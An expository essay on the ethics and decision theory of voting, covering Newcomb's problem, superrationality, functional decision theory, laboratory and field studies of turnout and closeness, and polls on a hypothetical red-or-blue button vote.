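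Punishment depended more on a voter's intention than on their position. Receivers took 1.33 points from a first voter who chose the unequal split and was then outvoted, although that voter had harmed nobody. Whether a voter had chosen the unequal split while that vote could still affect the outcome explained 25 percent of the variation in punishment by itself, compared with 12 percent for whether the voter had completed the majority.

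Some voters seem to have expected to be blamed for casting the vote that completed a majority. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal split when voting last in a tie, nine voted for the equal split as second voter after the first had chosen the unequal one, which left the decision to the third. Second voters in that position ended up with more points on average if they passed the decision on (7.75) than if they made it themselves (7.10).

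Voters who complete a majority may not reliably receive extra blame. *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (Kraus, 2023) used an extended version of the experiment that varied how participants gained the right to vote and made one of the splits the default. It did not reproduce the heavier punishment of the completing voter. Receivers punished voters according to how unkind their choices were.

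## Is my choice a sign of what others will choose?

Votes in a secret ballot are causally independent, but people who reason alike still tend to vote alike, so one person's choice can be a sign of what many others will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether voters may count those other votes when deciding what to do. If they may, a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding a referendum can become a 1 in 20 chance.

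### Causing and indicating

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, imagines that Belknap County in New Hampshire and Modoc County in California have voted very similarly in many national elections. Neither county influences the other. Their voters are alike, so they respond to the same pressures in the same way, just as two children, one in each county, will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13.

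A forecaster who sees the result in Belknap, New Hampshire, first can sensibly expect a similar one in Modoc, California. But switching a vote in Belknap has no effect on the result in Modoc. The dispute is about whether a Belknap voter who wants a candidate to win in Modoc should still count their own decision, as evidence of how Modoc will vote, as a reason to vote for that candidate.

### Two prisoners and a predictor

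Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, isolates the question. A person gets an opaque box that already holds either $1 million or nothing, and may also take a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would leave the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 cannot change what is in the opaque box, yet most people who take the $1,000 find the opaque box empty.

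Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma, a much more ordinary situation, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Two prisoners in separate rooms can each take or leave $1,000, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. The other prisoner plays the role of the predictor. A perfect copy of the first prisoner would be an excellent guide to what the first prisoner does, and a different person in the same position, though a poor copy, may still be a better guide than a coin flip.

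Even if the other prisoner is a poor copy, leaving the $1,000 can have the higher expected payoff. Suppose a prisoner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will make the same choice, whichever it is. On that belief, a prisoner who takes the $1,000 should expect $401,000 (the $1,000 plus a 40 percent chance of the million), and one who leaves it should expect $600,000. The two expected payoffs are equal when the chance of matching is 50.05 percent. In general, Lewis puts the break-even point at (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the small prize divided by the large one.

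*Evidential decision theory* ranks options by these conditional averages, so its followers leave the $1,000 whenever the chance of matching is above 50.05 percent. *Causal decision theory* ranks options by what they bring about. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because taking it makes a prisoner $1,000 richer and has no effect on whether he gets the million. His paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* responds to the objection that the people who leave the $1,000 are mostly the ones who end up rich. Lewis replies that the million is either already there or not, and that nobody is choosing whether to get it.

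Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis did not take his own points far enough. He imagines a universe in which everybody has a perfect double in the other half. Someone who wants a bird in the other half killed need only throw a stone at the matching bird in their own half. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it gets things done as well as real causing does. Voters are nothing like perfect doubles, but by Lewis's arithmetic very little likeness is needed if the prize is large compared with what the chooser gives up.

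### Superrationality

In 1983 Hofstadter sent 20 friends a letter asking each to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. He would pair each answer with the 19 others. Two Cs earned $3 each, two Ds earned $1 each, and when a D met a C, the D earned $5 and the C earned nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, but for any fixed set of answers from the others, D paid more than C.

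Hofstadter hoped for C. He argued that if reasoning alone can settle the question, 20 good reasoners will all reach the same answer, as they would if asked to divide 507 by 13. The result will be 20 Cs or 20 Ds, and each of them prefers 20 Cs. He called people who reason this way, and who can rely on each other to do so, *superrational*. The argument is the same if the other 19 answers are already in sealed envelopes. A pupil who corrects their answer to the division from 49 to 39 knows that the other pupils' sealed answers haven't changed, but now expects those answers to be 39 too.

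Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to the argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting would earn about three times as much as cooperating in such a group, and defected. Buresh treated his own inclinations as evidence of what the others would choose, but he treated the choice he was about to make as separate from theirs.

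Identical reasoners sometimes do best by choosing at random. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, 20 people can each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything if two or more claim it. Identical players should each roll a 20-sided die and claim the money only if it lands on one particular number, which gives about a 38 percent chance of exactly one claim.

Hofstadter tried the idea on his readers with a Luring Lottery, whose prize was $1 million divided by the number of entries. A reader could ask for any number of entries on one postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the rules carefully, and calculated that each should roll a die with 6,667 faces and enter once if a chosen face came up. The average prize would then have been nearly $520,000. Of the more than 2,000 people who wrote in, 1,133 asked for a single entry, but nine asked for a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros)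 and 14 for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros), so the prize was effectively nothing.

Randomizing would also help the five neighbours with their footbridge. Suppose again that at least three of them must pay 6 each to build it, and that it is worth 30 to each neighbour. If they must all follow the same rule, and know it, the best rule is for each to pay with probability 91 percent. They then build the bridge more than 99 percent of the time and gain 24.3 each on average, compared with 22.6 when each responds only to their own chance of being pivotal.

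Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who insisted on D, invented a dilemma that is closer to the button vote. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. This is a threshold decision in which all 20 must contribute by holding back. Holding back has the higher expected payoff if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the other 19 will all hold back. If they decide independently, each must be at least 88.6 percent likely to do so.

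Hofstadter would hold back without hesitation, while Wolf would press even among logicians. But Hofstadter came to see how a group could come to press, as Wolf would. Someone who suspects that one of the 20 might waver begins to waver too, realises that the others are probably wavering for the same reason, and ends up pressing. Hofstadter called this *reverberant doubt* and thought that quick reasoners might be more prone to it than slow ones. This is awkward for superrationality, because the likeness that lets people count on each other's cooperation also lets each of them infer that the others share their doubts.

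### The sum for a large vote

In the referendum with 10 million other voters and a yes share equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, the belief density at the threshold is 5, and one voter's chance of being pivotal is 1 in 2 million. Now suppose that a share *s* of the electorate will choose as this voter does, whichever way that is. If the voter chooses yes, the whole group adds *s* to the yes share, and if the voter chooses no, it adds nothing. The group's choice settles the result whenever the other yes votes fall short of the threshold by no more than *s*. Writing *f* for the belief density at the threshold and *n* for the number of other voters, and assuming that *s* is small compared with the spread of the belief:

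chance of deciding alone ≈ *f*/*n*

chance of deciding together with everyone who chooses alike ≈ *s* × *f*

The second is larger by a factor of *sn*, the number of people in the group. If 1 percent of the electorate, or 100,000 people, chooses alike, the chance rises from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 20.

A causal decision theorist uses only the first line, because the voter's choice adds one vote and doesn't affect the other 99,999. An evidential decision theorist uses the second line, regardless of why the voters are alike.

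Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory also allows for linked choices but links fewer people. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the theory holds that choosers should consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended one option or the other in their situation. This links the votes of people who follow the theory, but not those of people who merely had the same upbringing.

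The table applies this to a voter who would gain $5,000 from a yes result and would spend $10 worth of time voting yes. It assumes that 1 percent of voters choose alike and that one voter in 10,000 follows functional decision theory, an unrealistically high share.

| Theory | Votes that move with the voter's | Chance of deciding | Expected personal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 1 in 2 million | A quarter of a cent |
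| Evidential | 100,000 | 1 in 20 | $250 |
| Functional | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $2.50 |

Only the evidential voter has a selfish reason to vote, and breaks even when *s* is 0.04 percent, or 4,000 people.

The disagreement largely disappears for voters who count everybody's gains and costs equally. If a yes result is worth $100 to the average person, one vote brings an expected benefit of $500 for $10 of time, a ratio of 50 to 1. A group of 100,000 people whose choices are correlated brings an expected benefit of $50 million, but its members also spend $1 million worth of time, so the ratio is still 50 to 1. Correlation does make a difference to people who count only their own gains, because they compare the whole group's effect with one person's cost.

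The button vote is different again, because correlation gives a purely selfish person no reason to press blue. Someone who presses red survives even if everyone else also presses red.

Correlation can matter to a presser who values other lives. Suppose 10 percent of people will always press blue, 30 percent will always press red, and the other 60 percent all reason alike. If the 60 percent expect one another to press red, and each considers only their own press, they all press red and 800 million people die. If each instead treats their own choice as standing for the whole group's, they all press blue and everyone lives. If the like-minded group is only 35 percent and 55 percent are certain to press red, the same reasoning favours red, because blue would reach only 45 percent and the group would die along with the 10 percent who always press blue. When the like-minded group is tiny, the choice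 again depends on the expected number of lives, as it did for a single presser.

### How much similarity cooperation needs

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) defines an equilibrium for players who are only partly alike. A similarity of *b* means that if one player switches strategy, each of the others makes the same switch with probability *b*. It is an equilibrium for everyone to follow the same strategy if no player would expect to gain by switching, given the chance that others switch too. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* = 0, and when *b* = 1 everyone plays whichever strategy is best for all to play.

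They apply it to a public-goods game with *n* players, each of whom keeps one unit of money or contributes it. The organiser multiplies the contributions by *α* and divides the total equally among all the players. A contributor gets back only *α*/*n* from their own unit, which is less than 1. But if *b*(*n* − 1) others contribute with them on average, the return is *α*/*n* × (1 + *b*(*n* − 1)). This is more than 1 when *b* exceeds

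*b*\* = (*n* − *α*) / (*α*(*n* − 1))

The only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute when similarity is above *b*\*, and for nobody to contribute when it is below. With 100 players and a multiplier of 3, *b*\* is 97/297, or about 0.33. With a multiplier of 1.5, it is about 0.66. As the group grows, *b*\* approaches 1/*α*, so a group of a million needs only slightly more similarity than a group of 100 for everyone to contribute.

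This game has no threshold, since every contribution adds the same amount. If we apply the definition to the footbridge at a price of 6, everyone refusing to pay stops being an equilibrium once similarity passes about 21 percent. At that level, when one neighbour decides to pay, there is a one in five chance that at least two of the other four will also pay.

Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of behaviour and leave open whether it is rational. They note that a causal decision theorist will defect in the prisoner's dilemma at any level of similarity. They devised the concept for AI language models, which may share the same underlying system and so have better grounds than people for expecting to decide alike. They told nine models how similar the other player was, and six of them defected at 0 percent and cooperated fully at 100 percent. Under their formula, the switch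 to cooperation comes at 50 percent, but the models generally needed 60 to 80 percent. In a public-goods game with three players, most models cooperated much less.

### The voter's illusion

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could, before and after exercise. The experimenters told them that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type is linked to illness and early death. They told half of the students that exercise makes people with the healthy type more tolerant of cold, and the other half that it makes them less tolerant. After exercising, most students changed how long they kept their arm in the water in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, even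 though this could not change their heart type.

The second experiment was a questionnaire about an imaginary election. Respondents were asked to imagine that they supported Party A. Party A and its rival each had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters were independents. Some respondents read that the independents would decide the result, because supporters of the two parties would turn out at equal rates. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of study notes, the second group was more willing to vote and more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A.

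One person's ballot adds one vote in either story, but in the second, a supporter's own turnout is also a sign of whether Party A will win. Quattrone and Tversky used the term *voter's illusion* for confusing this sign with the vote's effect.

One objection, raised in the notes on Wikisum, is that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire. The finding also combines two attitudes. One is the belief that one's vote makes others vote, which is a mistake on any theory. The other is being keener to vote when one's vote is a sign of victory, which is a mistake if causal decision theory is right but is roughly what evidential decision theory recommends.

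The cold water experiment looks worse for evidential decision theory, which seems to recommend enduring pain to get good news about one's heart. Its defenders can reply that an extra minute in the water is a sign of a healthy heart only in someone who isn't staying in to produce that sign. Students who know they are holding on because of what they heard about hearts learn about their motives, not their hearts. But this reply also weakens the evidential case for voting. If people vote because doing so is a sign that others will, their votes are mainly a sign of others who vote for the same reason, and there may not be many of them.

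### Who chooses as I do?

A stranger's vote can be surprisingly strong evidence of the outcome. If a forecaster thinks the yes share is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, learning that one randomly chosen person voted yes raises the chance of a yes victory from 50 to 55 percent. Learning that the person voted no lowers it to 45 percent. If a voter could treat their own vote the same way, the chance of a yes victory would be 10 percentage points higher given a yes vote than given a no vote, without assuming anything about a like-minded group.

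But voters know their own opinions before they vote. Someone who has favoured the measure for months has already used that fact to guess how others will vote, so marking the ballot adds little evidence. The *s* in the formula is therefore much smaller than the share of people with similar views. It covers only those whose final decision would match the voter's even after the voter has taken into account everything they know about themselves.

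Another difficulty is that people who reason alike about whether to vote may support different candidates. Suppose that 100,000 people will all vote if one of them does, and that 55 percent of them prefer candidate A. Their decision to vote gives A a net gain of only 10,000 votes. If they split evenly, A gains no net votes, however closely their decisions are linked. This problem does not arise in Quattrone and Tversky's second story, because the supporters of the two parties turn out at different rates.

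The responses to Hofstadter's letter are some evidence about how alike people are. He sent the same letter to 20 friends and told them that they were about equally bright, yet 14 defected and 6 cooperated. Hofstadter later wished that he had stressed everyone's rationality more. He could also say that his argument applied only to superrational people, who would all have cooperated. That would defend the argument but make it apply to fewer people, and anyone who cooperated because they believed the other 19 were superrational would have earned $15.

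People and language models also respond to irrelevant similarities. Kundu and colleagues gave five language models similarity scores that supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how another player will choose. Only two of the models identified the scores as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. The researchers compare this to evidence that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

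One defence of evidential reasoning is that a voter does not need to know *s* accurately when the stakes are high. A voter with $5,000 at stake needs only 4,000 linked voters in an electorate of 10 million. But a voter with $100 at stake needs 200,000, or 2 percent of the electorate, and would need a good reason to think that so many people's decisions depend on the same argument as their own.

### Supposing the impossible

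Schwarz's main technical complaint about functional decision theory is that it requires people to suppose something mathematically impossible. Whether the theory recommends voting in a given situation is a mathematical fact, like the result of dividing 507 by 13. If it recommends voting, people must still ask what would happen if it recommended staying home. Mathematicians do reason from false assumptions, but they do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. Schwarz knows of no good model for calculating what would probably happen if a mathematical truth were false, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this an open question. This problem matters for voting because many people reason in ways that only resemble functional decision theory, and the theory does not yet determine whether their votes would change along with those of its followers.

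Schwarz wonders why we could not make the ordinary supposition that the chooser is the kind of person who votes. That would suit Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is studying the chooser. It is less clear that supposing this about one person would give us any reason to expect others to vote.

He also gives a case where the theory does badly. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. So the theory recommends that he have children and be miserable, although nothing he does now could affect whether he was born.

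Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who follow their theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. People known to follow the theory may face less blackmail, but someone who is already being blackmailed for $1 does better to pay. He also proposes a simpler way to get cooperation, which is to care about other people. Suppose that a prisoner and her clone will each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess, and that if only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A prisoner who minds her clone's years as much as her own needs no theory about how their choices are linked, because staying silent is never worse by her standards and is much better if the clone is silent too.

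The same remedy works for an ordinary election, where a vote's possible causal effect is often reason enough to cast it if the voter counts everyone's gains. It works less well when people's expectations are the obstacle. In the button vote, even people who would risk their lives for strangers will all press red if they expect each other to.

### Cooperation without correlation

Several economists and philosophers have looked for a way that people who expect others not to act could still act together, without treating anyone's choice as evidence of what others will choose. The economist John Harsanyi imagined 1,000 supporters of an excellent measure who expect 800 votes against it. If each votes only when their own vote is likely to be the 801st, few will vote, and the measure will fail. Harsanyi's *rule utilitarians* instead follow whichever rule would have the best results if they all followed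 it. The best rule would not require everyone to vote. If each supporter votes with probability 85 percent, the measure passes more than 99.99 percent of the time and about 150 supporters can stay home.

Harsanyi's contrast is too sharp for voters who are unsure about turnout, because a small chance of casting the 801st vote can be worth a short walk to the polls if the measure benefits everybody. His rule clearly does better when all 1,000 expect the others to stay at home. Given that expectation, each is right to stay at home, and they vote only if they follow the rule.

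Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni built this idea into a model of elections in 2006. Some supporters on each side are *ethical voters*, who follow the rule that would be best if all the ethical voters on their side followed it, given how the other side behaves. The rule is to vote if voting costs you less than a certain cutoff. Turnout in the model stays substantial however large the electorate is, and rises with the importance of the election. In the referendum where a yes result is worth $100 to the average person, with a belief density of 5, the best cutoff is about $500, which in this case is also the most that a single voter who counted everyone's gains would be willing to spend.

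In the economist John Roemer's *Kantian optimisation*, people who are already contributing ask themselves whether they would like everyone's contribution to change in the same proportion. Suppose three neighbours have pledged 40, 20 and 20 towards a bridge that costs 100. Each asks whether they would prefer every pledge to rise by a quarter, to 50, 25 and 25. If the bridge is worth more than 50 to the first neighbour and more than 25 to each of the others, they all say yes. None of them has to believe that raising their own pledge is a sign that the others will raise theirs.

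In *team reasoning*, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed separately, a person asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", and then does their part. This naturally suits Wolf's Dilemma, where everyone holding back and everyone pressing are both Nash equilibria. Individual reasoning alone does not determine which to choose, but a team should obviously hold back.

Bacharach allowed that some people may not think as members of the team. If those people press the button, the team's best plan is to hold back only if each classmate is at least 88.6 percent likely to think as a member, the same figure as for someone deciding alone. Sugden held that people have reason to do their part only if they are confident that others will do theirs. With team reasoning, I therefore have to estimate how many people see themselves as part of the team instead of how many choose as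 I do, which can be just as hard.

Everyone survives the button vote if all press red or all press blue, so asking what everyone should do does not by itself settle which to press. The difference between them matters when a rule has to allow for people who will not follow it. Agarwal observes that red saves everyone only if every person presses it, while blue needs just over half. This favours a rule of pressing blue if the people who would follow it, together with those who would press blue anyway, make up more than half of humanity. Otherwise, those who follow the rule die.

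## Do people choose by their chance of being pivotal?

Someone who votes only to affect the result should be more willing to vote when one vote is more likely to decide it. That chance is higher in small electorates and close contests, and in equilibrium it is slightly higher for the smaller side. Real elections rarely give a clean test of these predictions because nobody can observe how much each voter values winning or how burdensome they find voting, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter sets both.

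### Turnout in the laboratory

Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, held elections in groups of 3, 9, 27 and 51 people. The groups of nine split either 4 against 5 or 3 against 6. Everyone on the winning side earned 105 points and everyone on the losing side earned 5. Anyone who abstained also collected a private bonus, which the computer drew at random from 0 to 55 points, so voting meant giving up that bonus.

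Turnout fell as the groups grew, rose when the sides were nearly equal, and was higher on the smaller side, all as the theory predicts. Groups of nine voted about as often as they should in equilibrium, but larger groups voted more often than predicted. In a nearly even contest, equilibrium turnout is about 30 percent with 27 voters and 24 percent with 51, and it is lower still in a lopsided contest. Duffy and Tavits report in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions* (2008) that actual turnout in groups of those sizes was about 37 percent.

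Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students at National Taiwan University. Each student took part in at least 100 elections. Before each one, they stated the largest bonus they would give up to vote. The computer then drew the bonus and voted or abstained for them.

| Election | Side | Turnout | Equilibrium prediction |
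|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 6 | Smaller | 51.5% | 41.3% |
| 3 against 6 | Larger | 41.7% | 37.4% |
| 4 against 5 | Smaller | 59.4% | 46.0% |
| 4 against 5 | Larger | 52.0% | 45.2% |

Closeness and side again had the predicted effects, but turnout was higher than predicted even in groups of nine. Students also changed their limits after elections in which one vote had mattered. Kuo and Wang could explain the extra voting by assuming that students on the smaller side valued winning or tying at about 17 points more than the money it earned them, where the prize was 100 points. On that assumption, the larger side's high turnout was a sensible response to keen opponents.

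Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) compared turnout under two voting rules in the laboratory. Under winner-take-all, only a pivotal vote matters, while under proportional power sharing every vote shifts the division of power slightly. The results broadly matched their theory, which predicts higher turnout under winner-take-all when the sides are about equal and under power sharing when there is a clear underdog.

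### What voters believe about their chances

These experiments infer people's beliefs from their votes, but Duffy and Tavits asked for the beliefs directly. In each of four sessions, 20 students formed two teams of ten and played 20 rounds. Students voted by buying a token for 18 cents, and each member of the team with more tokens won $1. A coin toss before each round decided which team would win a tie. Students then stated the probability that their own decision would be decisive, earning up to 10 cents for accuracy, and chose whether to buy a token.

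A student who cares only about money should buy whenever the stated probability of being decisive is above 18 percent. Students bought 52 percent of the time when it was above that level and 40 percent of the time when it was below. Allowing for what had happened in earlier rounds, Duffy and Tavits estimated that a typical student would buy 15 percent of the time if sure of not being decisive and 34 percent of the time if sure of being decisive. Even a student sure that spending 18 cents would bring in a dollar would therefore decline about two-thirds of the time.

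Students also overestimated their chance of being decisive. They put it at 33 percent on average, but they were decisive in only about 15 percent of cases. The most common answers were 0 and 50 percent, and some of those who said 50 may have meant that they didn't know. A shorter definition of "decisive" did not help in the one session that used it. The gap narrowed with experience over the 20 rounds, though most students kept overestimating.

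The students' mistakes cost them almost nothing. They earned about 1 percent more than they would have in equilibrium, so they had little reason to correct themselves. The theory predicts that the team that would win a tie votes less, but that team voted more in all seven sessions, including three in which nobody had to state a belief. This result also ran against Levine and Palfrey's finding about smaller sides.

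### Noisy choice

Levine and Palfrey explain the excess voting with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and do so more often when the difference is small. In the version that Duffy and Tavits give, the probability of voting is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*λ*(*c* − *p*)))

where *c* is the cost of voting as a fraction of the prize, *p* is the believed pivot probability, and *λ* measures how sharply people respond to the difference. Levine and Palfrey estimated *λ* at about 7. With a cost of 18 percent of the prize, someone who believes that they have no chance of being pivotal then votes 22 percent of the time. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 55 percent of the prize, as in Levine and Palfrey's elections, about 17 percent of a huge electorate would vote even though no one could expect to matter.

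That much noise does not fit how Duffy and Tavits's students voted. On average, they put their chance of being pivotal at 33 percent. At that probability the formula gives a 74 percent chance of voting, but turnout in those sessions was 47 percent. Either the students chose much more erratically than that noise level implies, or they did not act on the probabilities they stated.

Whenever the cost of voting exceeds the expected benefit, the formula gives a probability of voting below one half. About two thirds of eligible Americans voted in the 2020 presidential election, so if voters are selfish and voting has a real cost, noise can explain only part of the turnout.

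### Volunteers in groups

In the volunteer's dilemma, noise in people's choices can make larger groups less likely to end up without a volunteer, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. Axel Franzen's *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (1995) reports a single-round experiment in which about 65 percent of people in pairs volunteered, compared with about 20 to 35 percent in groups of 21 to 101. The equilibrium rate for 101 people would be around 1 percent. If each of 101 people volunteers independently with a probability of 20 percent, the chance that nobody does is less than one in a billion.

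Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found the same pattern in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017). Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but groups without a volunteer became rarer, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. A quantal response model fitted these choices, whether or not it included some concern for others. If people volunteer even at a small rate that does not depend on being needed, a large enough group is almost certain to have a volunteer, though the effect in a pair is small.

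### Closeness in real elections

More than 100 studies have examined whether turnout is higher in close elections, and they generally find that it is. But parties advertise more in close races, and an important issue can produce both a close result and a high turnout.

To test whether expecting a close race makes people more likely to vote, experimenters have told randomly chosen voters that a race is close. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, did this during the 2010 elections for US state governors. They asked people how close they expected the race to be, showed them a poll that pointed to either a close or a lopsided result, and asked again. People changed their estimates after seeing the polls, and they overestimated the probability of a very close finish. Those who came to expect a closer race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment in the 2014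 elections also found little relationship between poll information and turnout.

Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler studied an unusually direct case. A 2010 race for the Massachusetts legislature ended in an exact tie, and the state held the election again. Telling voters about the tie before the second election had no clear effect on overall turnout.

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion from Swiss referenda. About 90 percent of voters in Geneva vote by post, and the canton records how many ballots arrive each day. A national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote. Across 52 referenda, turnout before the poll appeared did not vary with how close the poll turned out to be. When the poll was closer by one standard deviation, turnout then rose by 0.4 percentage points on each of the next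 three days. Newspaper advertising also increased after close polls, but only from the third day, so it cannot have caused the initial rise.

Two further comparisons suggest that the poll affected turnout by changing people's beliefs. Cantons whose newspapers gave close polls more coverage had higher turnout. Before national polls began in 1998, closeness had some association with turnout in municipalities that usually voted like the country as a whole, but none in unusual ones, where talking to neighbours was a poor guide to the national result. Once polls began, the association was almost the same in both kinds of municipality.

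Closer polls also raised turnout more in places that supported the trailing side. In Bursztyn and colleagues' simulations, this effect was large enough to reverse some referenda. Levine and Palfrey likewise found higher turnout on the smaller side, but Duffy and Tavits found higher turnout on the favoured team.

The experimental results and the Swiss evidence may both be right. In the last weeks of a campaign, voters who receive no message from the experimenter still see polls, so their beliefs may hardly differ from those of voters who do receive one. Gerber and colleagues warn that the strength of their evidence depends on how far their polls changed beliefs. For *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) telephoned voters in seven states and told them that contests of a certain type had been decided by either few or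 many votes, without giving news about any particular race. The message about few votes raised turnout more than an ordinary reminder to vote did.

Whom people vote for can also depend on which votes could matter. In Peru's 2026 general elections, logistical failures delayed voting at 13 locations in the south of Lima, so about 55,000 registered voters could see estimates and partial results before voting. *Information and voting* (2026) compares these locations with similar ones that voted on time. The results are consistent with voters considering a presidential candidate's chance of reaching the runoff, though their choices for the legislature changed differently.

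### Why people vote anyway

The experiments and the Swiss polls leave little doubt that many people respond to how close a vote is. It is harder to explain why so many vote when their chance of being pivotal is tiny.

Duffy and Tavits suggest that voters overestimate their chance of being pivotal. But the students in their study overestimated it by a factor of only about two. A voter who would gain $5,000 from winning and spends $10 worth of time voting needs a pivot probability of at least 1 in 500 for voting to be worthwhile. If the real figure is 1 in 10 million, the voter has to be wrong by a factor of 20,000. Some people may be that wrong, since ordinary voters get almost no feedback that would correct them. Even so, Gerber and colleagues changed people's estimates of closeness without changing their turnout, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains turnout by those estimates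 alone.

A poll can affect turnout more when voters care only a little about others. Suppose voting costs $10, a referendum result is worth $100 to the average person, and a poll moves a voter's forecast from 55 percent to 50, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The belief density at the threshold rises from 4.6 to 10, and the expected benefit of one vote to everyone rises from about $460 to about $1,000. Voters who count strangers' gains as fully as their own would vote with or without the poll. If they count a stranger's gain at a fiftieth of their own, the benefit rises from about $9 to $20, and the poll leads them to vote.

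*Altruism and Voting* develops a full model of this kind, in which voters are unsure how much support each side has. The model predicts that turnout will be large, will rise with the importance and closeness of the election, and will be higher on the side with less support. These predictions mostly match the data, but turnout would also rise in close races if voters just felt more influential in them, as in Meir and Ghalme's model.

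Duty and social pressure can have large effects without any change in the pivot probability. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to randomly selected households before a 2006 Michigan primary. Turnout was 29.7 percent among people who got no letter. A letter that appealed to civic duty raised it by 1.8 percentage points, and one that listed which neighbours had voted in recent elections and promised an updated list afterwards raised it by 8.1 points. The laboratory studies remove these influences by design, since Duffy and Tavits's students bought "tokens" and never heard the word "vote". So they show that people turn out without a sense of duty, but they don't measure how much duty adds in a real election.

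People may also vote to express a view. If so, they should be more likely to support the fairer option when the pivot probability is small, because their vote is then less likely to reduce their own payoff. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni tested this in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009) by varying the chance that a participant's choice would count. When that chance was low, the ethical option did better against the option that paid voters more.

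The experiment with mice, in which people in groups were more willing to kill for money, seems to contradict this. But each participant in that experiment could take €10 whatever the others did, whereas voters get the selfish gain only if their side wins. When one choice barely affects the outcome, people tend to take a private reward they can get regardless. If the reward depends on a vote, they can vote for what they think is right with little effect on whether they get it.

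### Polls on the button vote

In the button vote, pressing red protects the presser whatever the others do, so it carries a private reward, as in the mouse experiments. Answering a poll about the vote brings no such reward, so people can say what they think is right without giving anything up.

YouGov put the question to 1,112 American adult citizens from 1 to 5 May 2026. A random half read Urban's wording, and the other half read the same text with blue changed to yellow and red to purple.

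| Version | Risky button | Safe button | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and red (562 people) | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Yellow and purple (550 people) | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The colours made little difference overall, and gaps of this size between two half-samples could be chance. Republicans, whose party colour is red, may be an exception, as 49 percent chose blue in one version and 63 percent chose yellow in the other. Democrats chose blue and yellow at almost the same rates, 75 and 73 percent. Each half had only about 160 Republicans, so even a 14-point gap is weak evidence.

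Both versions keep Urban's sentence about everyone surviving, so the comparison doesn't test rewordings that make blue sound like a pointless gamble. Soave suspects that those would get a different result, but cites no poll that tried one. One participant in *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* (2026), a discussion on the forum The Motte, says they would probably press blue under Urban's wording and red if the question called red "live" and blue "potentially die".

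In the same discussion, a forum member copied down a running count of Urban's own poll, which stood at 57.9 percent blue and 42.1 percent red. The respondents were whoever saw the post and chose to answer. Another member reports that Urban replied to his own post during the voting to say that blue was "hanging on by a thread", and suspects that this brought in more blue votes. If it did, the effect resembles that of a close Swiss poll, but with nothing at stake. According to Pirate Wires, the YouTuber MrBeast got nearly identical results from his audience.

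YouGov's panel favoured blue more than Urban's readers did. Excluding people who were not sure, 77 percent of those who read the original wording chose blue. YouGov selected and weighted its respondents to resemble the adult population, so its figure is the better guide to what Americans say. But it covers only the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people.

What people say may differ from what they would do. Agarwal notes that those who answer blue may be more inclined to present themselves well, while those who answer red may be reporting more accurately how they would act. By YouGov's figures, if everyone who was unsure pressed red, blue would still win unless more than a fifth of those who said blue also switched. Fear of death could easily make that many people switch, especially once they began to wonder how many others would.

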